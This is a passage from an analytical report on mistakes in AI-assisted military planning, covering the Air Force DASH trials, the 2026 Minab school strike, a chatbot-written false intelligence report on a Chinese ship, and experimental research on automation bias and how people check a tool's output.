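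| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon or other asset to use | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | 10 from software, 3 from people | Similar error rates again |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What the whole course of action should be | Under a minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | No count published | 97% workable from the best program, 48% from people |

The DASH 2 times and option counts come from Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the trials. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from them that the software was 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per option. But the team's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave figures of only 16 times the speed and 30 times the options, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air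 Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two officers were probably measuring different things. Claude may have counted only the time taken to generate options, and Ohlund also the time taken to choose from them.

### Quick plans that would not have worked

General Claude told reporters in September 2025 that the machine-written plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the general's example of a program that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud, which can block the weapon's view. Such a plan can look sensible because the weapon suits the target and is within range. To find the fault, a battle manager has to know how the weapon works and check the weather. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in the trial, told DefenseScoop that the software also produced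 inaccurate results or failed to recognise certain messages, which suggested that the Air Force needed to organise its data better.

General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "checks and balances". The official summary, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that about 70% of one program's recommendations were valid and that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. One fault must therefore have caused at least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations.

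A repeated fault is easy to repair once someone finds it, but until then it can spoil every option on a list, so ten options may be no safer than one. Longer lists also take longer to check. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 per problem would be invalid. The programs ranked their results, so a battle manager would not have to read them all, but the Air Force has not published how many of the top-ranked ones were invalid.

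### Whether DASH 3 fixed the problem

DASH 3 set a different task from DASH 2, so the apparent large improvement in its results is not a like-for-like comparison. Companies had to produce whole courses of action instead of matching weapons to targets. General Claude said that many of the companies from DASH 2 took part in DASH 3, but the Air Force has not disclosed whether one of them made the program that scored 97%.

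DASH 3 also gave the software little chance to repeat the infrared mistake. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Closing an airfield tests whether a program can change a route, but not whether it will choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trial, described weather as an important part of DASH 3 in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, while Ohlund said it was not a primary focus.

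Ohlund also reported that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in DASH 3. The earlier fault was a different kind of error, since the infrared weapon and the target both existed in the scenario.

### How the Air Force judged the plans

The Air Force called a successful plan "viable and tactically valid" but has not published the rule for deciding which plans qualified. The request for proposals, reproduced by BidNet Direct, lists what the organisers wanted to measure, including missed decisions, speed, accuracy and the operator's confidence, but it does not set a pass mark for a plan or name any judges. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing helped run the trials, but the published accounts do not identify it as the judge.

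The pass mark could greatly affect the results. If a plan has ten parts and fails when any one of them is wrong, a crew that gets each part right 93% of the time would produce a workable plan only 48% of the time. The same crew might score far higher if the judges allowed small repairs. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. If such plans counted as viable, the pass mark may have been fairly low, and a fair comparison would require the judges to be equally lenient towards plans written by people.

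None of the accounts reports that the judges were kept from knowing who or what wrote each plan. Judges who knew might have favoured the software they were helping to develop, or been harder on it. A fairer test would remove the labels, put all the plans into the same format because layout might also reveal their origin, mix them up, and have at least two experts score each one independently.

The published comparison also sets the best program against people in general. If seven programs each produced workable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average through luck alone. It would be fairer to compare people in general with the average of all the programs, or the best human crew with the best program.

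### Whether the trial handicapped people

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers deliberately made the trial hard for the human planners, putting them under stress and giving them an hour to solve problems involving several military services. Most had trained mainly for air operations. One enlisted participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's signals.

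People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's aims and spreadsheets of weapons data. The data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures that battle managers normally use, so even familiar equipment could have unfamiliar numbers. Unlike the computer, which Ohlund said does not forget, people forgot or misremembered some of this material.

The time limit may have been fair, because battle managers do have to make urgent decisions. But the 48% figure applies to hurried work on unfamiliar problems. To find out how much of the difference was due to the deadline, the organisers could give some crews twice as long. They could also test crews on the air operations they had trained for.

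The share of viable plans may understate the software's advantage because it leaves out problems left without a plan, and in a real battle a missed problem could be as serious as a bad plan. In DASH 1, the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone.

According to Ohlund, the best program also had help from its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. Somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and a mistake in it, like the wrong weight on the Emirates flight, could affect every plan.

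### What a simulation leaves out

In the trial, the briefing gave the odds that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. These figures were correct by definition, so software that stored and applied them perfectly had an advantage. In a real conflict, such as the 2026 war with Iran, the figures can be wrong, and an enemy will try to make them wrong, so applying them perfectly may not produce a workable plan.

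Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. By the same arithmetic as for the trip itineraries, software that got each step right 97% of the time would complete all 13 without an error in about 67% of plans. Ohlund said none of the programs in DASH 3 was ready for operational use.

The Air Force began combining the steps in May 2026, in a trial called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that each simulation used three programs from different teams, one for each of the decisions tested in 2025. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the crew could now do five or six in that time. But the crew had also had a week's practice by then. Having half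 the crews start with the software and half without it, as in the Czech mapping experiment, would separate the effect of the software from that of practice.

The battle managers in MASH served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve software quickly but is poorly suited to impartial scoring. Ohlund said in July that the analysis was still under way. A further DASH trial in 2026 compared crews with and without the software, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not report what share of the plans were viable.

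### What an advantage for the software would show

If the DASH 3 result is sound, it shows that people working quickly with a large amount of unfamiliar data wrote many more unworkable plans than the best program did. It does not show that battle managers make as many mistakes in their usual work, or that giving them the software leads to better final decisions. The request for proposals asked how accurate decisions made by people and software together would be, but the 97% figure is for machine-written plans.

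In the formula from the start of the report, the people's error rate (*h*) was 52% and the best program's (*e*) was 3%. At those rates, the software would reduce errors even if people caught none of its mistakes, as long as they did not spoil too many of its good plans. The quality of human checking would matter much more in a case like DASH 2, where software and people made errors at about the same rate. There, the software would improve the final plans only if people repaired more of them than they spoiled. The Air Force has not published how often its battle managers repaired or spoiled plans.

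### How cadets and the public responded to wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets mentioned earlier, measured how often people accept a machine's mistake in a simpler military task. In May 2025, 236 cadets completed the experiment. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. This comparison group came from nine countries, including the United States, and had been surveyed in 2022.

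Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether its source had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice.

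When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. These figures better approximate *m*, the share of a tool's errors that remain, than the 3.9% and 9.0% reported earlier, because those were shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

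The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure ability only roughly.

The study found no significant difference between cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%) in algorithm aversion, which it defined as rejecting correct advice from the AI. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the design would produce about 524 easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, and the researchers counted 516 and 1,592. They therefore seem to have included nearly all of these rounds, even those in which the AI agreed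 with the participant. If so, a participant who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

Cadets paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the source had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. For the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

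The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Cadets scored higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI (0.41 out of 1, against 0.25), yet that score did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. West Point's selection of students or the three years between the two surveys could also explain the results. Testing the training's effect would require giving it to randomly chosen cadets first and comparing them with cadets who had not yet received it.

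## Targeting and interception errors in the 2026 Iran war

In the Air Force's trials of planning software, every figure in the briefing was correct by definition. When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its planners had to use records that were sometimes years out of date. On the first day, a strike on a school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Later that spring, a false intelligence report written with a chatbot nearly led American personnel to board a Chinese ship.

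### What is known about the Minab strike

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). US military records still listed the school's site as an IRGC facility.

US officials have said little publicly about the strike. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the military had opened a formal investigation, and a US official told The Washington Post (2026) that early findings pointed to an American strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September,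 according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published them or announced a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because an army must take all feasible precautions even when it does not mean to hit civilians. These findings cover who struck the school and whether the strike was lawful, but they do not explain how the planning went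 wrong.

Most of what is known about the planning comes from anonymous officials who described the unpublished investigation to reporters. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September report, which *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises. The Los Angeles Times and CNN had published similar accounts in the summer. The reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. The intelligence agency discussed in the Los Angeles Times story sent its reply to Bloomberg, so Bloomberg may even have produced that story. The satellite images are firmer evidence because outsiders can examine them.

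The death tolls also differ. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the highest, which comes from Iranian state media. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) gives another in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

| Source | People killed |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, cited by EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |
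| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 |
| UN and Iranian officials, cited by Livingstone, March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| UN communication, July, cited by EconoTimes | At least 168 |
| Crootof, April | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen, July | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children alone, so someone may have confused the two.

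### How the school stayed on the target list

The school was once inside the naval base. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reported that the images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst comparing a recent image with one from before 2013 could have seen that the site had changed.

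In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times story, reports that the analyst flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A program could have matched the analyst's report to the database entry by their coordinates and alerted someone to the reported changes at a site still listed as a naval facility.

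The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. *Defense Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes the technical and operational risks in developing MARS.

The outdated entry then passed through the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other data so that staff can plan strikes in one program. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school's site. Maven also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. It could have compared the entry with the analyst's note or a public map, but only if someone had connected it to them.

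People were supposed to check the targets too. The base was a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which military lawyers scrutinise the target list and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of images. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. A reviewer with only the outdated record and a single image would have had little reason to ask for one, but an internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

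The last opportunity came when commanders approved the targets. CNN's sources told Cohen that the databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The commanders could have compared each target's last review date with the planned strike date and held back those with the oldest reviews until someone had checked them again. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for testing the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

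Checking the targets might not have taken much time. The United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, the whole list would have taken 500 hours, or 20 hours each for 25 analysts. The half hour and the 25 analysts are invented figures, and Central Command may not have had that many suitable people to spare. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017. He also thought that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

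### Old images, staff cuts and reliance on software

None of the contributing causes named in the accounts fully explains the strike. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall appeared, and should have shown it. Newer images might have made the school easier to recognise, but someone would still have had to look at them and correct the record.

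Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Pentagon launched a civilian-harm programme in 2022 and ended it in 2025. The programme's strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In July, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

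Current and former officials told ProPublica, which published Allam's article, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Their opinion was informed, but it concerned many operations and did not establish what would have happened at Minab. A team of ten might have missed one school among 1,000 targets, particularly if it started from the same database. But it would have had a reason to ask who was using the building, and the people compiling a list of naval facilities may not have asked that.

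The third reported cause is that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, according to Bloomberg's sources. The sources did not describe how those staff would have treated the same site if it had been on a list compiled by hand.

It may not be possible to say which cause mattered most, because each failure made a difference only in combination with the others. An updated record would probably have prevented the strike even with a small staff, and a careful reviewer working from the old record could have prevented it too.

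Other planners cannot easily learn from the Pentagon's findings until it publishes them. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while commanders were still launching strikes. As of early July, the military had not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

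### Whether AI was to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. AI mainly helped the military identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was known and fixed.

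Six months later, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to the software, reporting that Maven had recommended the site. But it described Maven as informing a human decision, and did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, took a similar view at a conference on 23 October. He said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation.

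These accounts can all be true. People left a wrong entry in a database, software turned it into a recommendation, and a person approved the strike. It remains disputed whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The military's records already listed the site as an IRGC facility, so planners working by hand might have chosen it too, though they might also have produced a shorter list that left it out. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. If Maven is credited with identifying those targets, its role is hard to dismiss when one of the targets is a school.

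Speed can also increase the number of errors without making any single target more likely to be wrong. Suppose one record in 200 is badly wrong. A list of 100 targets will contain an average of 0.5 such records, and a list of 1,000 will contain an average of five. If reviewers have the same total time for each list, they will have a tenth as much time per target on the longer one.

### How Central Command changed its checks

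After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

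An automated check of a target is independent only if it uses data other than the entry being checked. If Maven had used the same database entry for Minab again, the result would still have been a naval facility. A recent satellite image, a public map or a business listing could have contradicted the entry. An analyst who has already read "naval facility" may also mistake a playground for a parade ground, so it would be better for another person or a separate model to describe the building before being given its military label.

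AI may also misread the image. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed since then, and recognising a vehicle differs from recognising a school, but the figures are a reason to test the new checks before relying on them.

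Testers could put known schools and clinics on a practice list with military labels and count how many the system flags. They would also need to count false alarms. If five of 1,000 targets were wrong, and the system flagged four of them and 5% of the correct ones, reviewers would have about 54 cases to examine. That is manageable, unlike the thousands of warnings on the cargo ship Muros. The published accounts of the changes give no such figures.

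Public information can also be wrong. A map may be out of date, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. When sources conflict, someone therefore has to look more closely and resolve the conflict before the strike. Commanders had already been able to bypass the warnings about old intelligence.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official database. If it flags a wrong entry and an analyst removes that target from the day's list, the entry stays wrong until someone changes it. Another planner could use the wrong entry months later, much as planners did after the analyst's note in 2019.

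### The Chinese ship

That spring, an intelligence report circulating within the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

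The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then re-examined the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and judged that the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

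The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but the standard format made the claim look better supported than it was. Readers of such a report can normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, because writing one used to require some of that work. A chatbot can produce the headings and the confident tone without doing that work.

In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists industrial pumps, an intercepted message seems to name the buyer, and a website appears to connect that buyer to a weapons programme. If each link has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is only about 34%. The summary "The ship is carrying pumps for a weapons programme" is easier to read than the three links, but it leaves out the doubt about each. A more useful report would show the manifest entry, the message and the website separately,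 and mark which conclusions came from the chatbot.

The check worked because the officials went back to the original material. If they had only reread the report or checked its format, they would probably have found nothing wrong. They also had some advantages over the people who reviewed the Minab target. They were examining one ship instead of about 1,000 targets, an operation against a Chinese vessel was likely to attract attention, and the aircraft could still turn back after takeoff.

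Officials still discovered the error late, and perhaps by luck. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that CNN's report does not make clear how they discovered it. A routine procedure might catch the next false report too, but a check that depended on one person happening to be suspicious might not be repeated. CNN also reported that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

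### Whether human approval is a safeguard

Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide whether to carry out a strike. Keating and Crootof both argue that this is not enough to prevent mistakes.

Crootof writes that having a human in the loop "is not a solution", partly because of automation bias. Her example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By her account, the ship's combat system marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted that identification. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

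People can also catch a machine's mistake. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Officials likewise questioned the evidence about the Chinese ship instead of simply approving the next step.

Others reply that military planners made serious intelligence errors long before they used AI. The Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, obtained by The New York Times, showed deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. The Los Angeles Times reported that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Crootof herself lists American strikes in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on misidentified people in 2021, which killed ten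 civilians. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers". She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

The reply is a good reason not to blame AI for every wrong target, but a poor defence of human approval, because people approved the earlier strikes too. It also does not show whether AI has made such errors more or less common. That would require comparing the number of wrongly identified targets per 1,000 strikes with and without the software, counted in the same way and including mistakes that killed nobody. The Pentagon has not published those figures for Iran.

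A commander who receives only the words "naval facility" and a set of coordinates can judge whether a naval facility is worth attacking, but not whether the building at those coordinates is one. To judge that, the commander or someone on the staff needs a recent image, the date of the last review, any conflicting notes and enough time to read them. At Minab, the commanders reportedly had a warning that the intelligence was old, and they approved the strikes anyway.

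## Which checks catch a tool's mistakes

Human checks missed the wrong target at Minab but caught the false report about the Chinese ship. Researchers have tested several ways of helping people catch such mistakes, usually with one person using one tool.

### Why a reliable tool is hard to check

If a tool makes one error in 100 plans, a new user has an 82% chance of seeing none in the first 20 (0.99²⁰). Most users will therefore form their habits before they see a mistake.

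A clean record is also limited evidence that a tool is reliable. The true error rate after *n* faultless trials could still be about 3/*n*, according to a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. After 60 faultless plans, that is 5%, because a tool that was wrong 5% of the time would still get through 60 plans without an error about one time in 20. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes 300 faultless plans. At five plans a week, that takes more than a year, someone has to check every plan properly, and a software update may restart the count.

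Rare errors also take a long time to find. If a tool is wrong in one of every 100 plans and checking a plan takes ten minutes, a planner will spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error found, even if the check never misses one.

### How people check after a run of correct answers

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested how people check a tool that has always been right. In their simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, equipment occasionally failed, and the operator had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

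In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained on the system and passed a test. Fourteen then worked without help, and the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The researchers told that group that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The aid still reduced errors overall. On the first 18 faults, aided students were right almost every time and unaided students about 91% of the time. Over all 19 faults, aided students made about 0.4 errors each and unaided students about 1.7.

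Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer than usual on each reading. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking but not seeing". If a log or checklist recorded only whether someone opened the right page, all 11 would appear to have checked.

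In the second experiment, 88 students used an aid that also carried out the repair once they approved it. The critical wrong diagnosis came after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had seen a different wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

| Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
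| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. The paper gives a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test on the same figures gives about 0.05, so the evidence is moderate. The failure's effect on behaviour outlasted its effect on trust. Trust ratings dropped sharply and then slowly recovered, but students who had met the early failure kept examining 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

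The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, which does not support the idea that people check less after each correct answer. However, a two-hour session cannot reproduce months of routine use. In the first experiment, students did gradually stop looking at readings that were useful but not essential.

Studies also conflict on whether people check a tool less when it does more of the work. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments on aircraft icing and military command decisions in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a specific action. In their first experiment, similar shares of students followed the wrong diagnosis whether or not the aid also planned and carried out the repair. In an earlier study with nearly the same task, the people whose aid was the most automated checked it the most. That aid waited for a fixed time before acting, so its users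 gained nothing by approving quickly.

### Time pressure, and what carries over from medicine

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the tumour-sample experiment mentioned earlier, also tested time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round. With the AI, their average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points.

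The countdown did not change how often experts switched from a right judgement to a wrong one after wrong AI advice, which happened in 19 of 280 cases both with and without it. But in these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure. In a statistical model, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41 without the countdown, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one earlier study in which time pressure made people rely on automation more, and another in which they relied on it less.

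Giving two estimates similar weight is often sensible because their errors partly cancel out, but near a threshold it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The study used a threshold of 25%. If an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI gives 40%, the average is 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

The design leaves some doubt about the size of both effects. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 spoiled judgements may reflect ordinary variation in an expert's estimates.

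The results apply best to planning tasks that also produce a single number, such as a fuel or time estimate. They apply less well to choosing a route, because a planner cannot average a northern and a southern detour when the storm lies between them. Errors should also be easier to catch in planning, because planners can test many parts of a plan against written limits, while pathologists estimate these percentages quickly by eye and experts often disagree.

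Planning is harder in other ways. The researchers had a reference answer for every image, but a planner rarely learns whether a rejected route would have been better. One wrong record can also affect every plan that uses it, whereas a wrong reading of a tumour sample usually affects one patient.

### When checking is cheap

Checking a truck's route against weight limits takes little work. If an 18-tonne truck has to cross 30 bridges, the checker compares the truck's weight with each bridge's recorded limit and rejects the route if any limit is below 18 tonnes. A computer can do this instantly, but errors in the recorded limits can make the result wrong.

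Showing that no better route exists is much harder, because any of the alternatives might be better. Even the twelve errands in Hayes-Roth's exercise had about 479 million possible orders. A checker who tries ten of them and finds no improvement has learned very little about the rest, and a complete check means solving the problem again.

A rough limit can sometimes replace the full check. If the destination is 80 km away in a straight line and the truck cannot exceed 90 km/h, no route can take less than 53 minutes. A proposed route of 58 minutes is therefore within five minutes of the best possible. In mountains, where the proposed route might take two hours, the same calculation would not help much.

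People tend to complete less of a check when it takes more work. In the first life-support experiment, students completed 98% of the necessary steps when they only had to look at two readings, but 91% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. The students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip those adjustments.

### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

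One way to prevent anchoring is to have people reach their own answer before they see the tool's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept a recommendation. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes the other designs as slowing the decision down and letting people choose whether and when to see the recommendation.

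These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. However, participants rated the most effective designs lowest and preferred easier systems with which they performed poorly. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than others, so a company might see less improvement among the staff who need it most.

The main drawback is the added time. If planning by hand takes 20 minutes and reviewing a tool's plan takes five, doing both takes 25, longer than working without the tool. A planner could save time by writing down only a rough travel time or the main choice, such as which side of a storm to pass, and comparing that with the tool's answer.

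Many experiments make participants decide first only to measure how much they rely on advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, participants gave an answer, saw the advice and then answered again. This design lets researchers count both the errors that the advice corrected and the right answers that it led people to change to wrong ones. But deciding first reduces over-reliance, so such experiments may underestimate over-reliance among people who see the tool's answer straight away.

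### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation can help people notice a tool's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with AI labels. When the label was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who received no AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on the same questions. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the online participants.

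Reviews of many experiments also disagree. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected performance. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that AI help improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. This was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so something else about the experiments with explanations could have caused the difference.

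An explanation's effect on over-reliance may depend on whether it makes the tool's answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. For example, "This route avoids the Mill Lane bridge, which has a 12-tonne limit" gives a planner something specific to look up, unlike "This route balances speed and safety."

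A tool's displayed confidence can help people decide which plans to check. Among 1,000 plans with ten errors, a tool might mark 100 plans as doubtful, and those might contain seven of the errors. A planner who checked only the marked plans could find 70% of the errors with 10% of the work of checking them all. If the marks were unrelated to the errors, checking 100 plans would find about one error.

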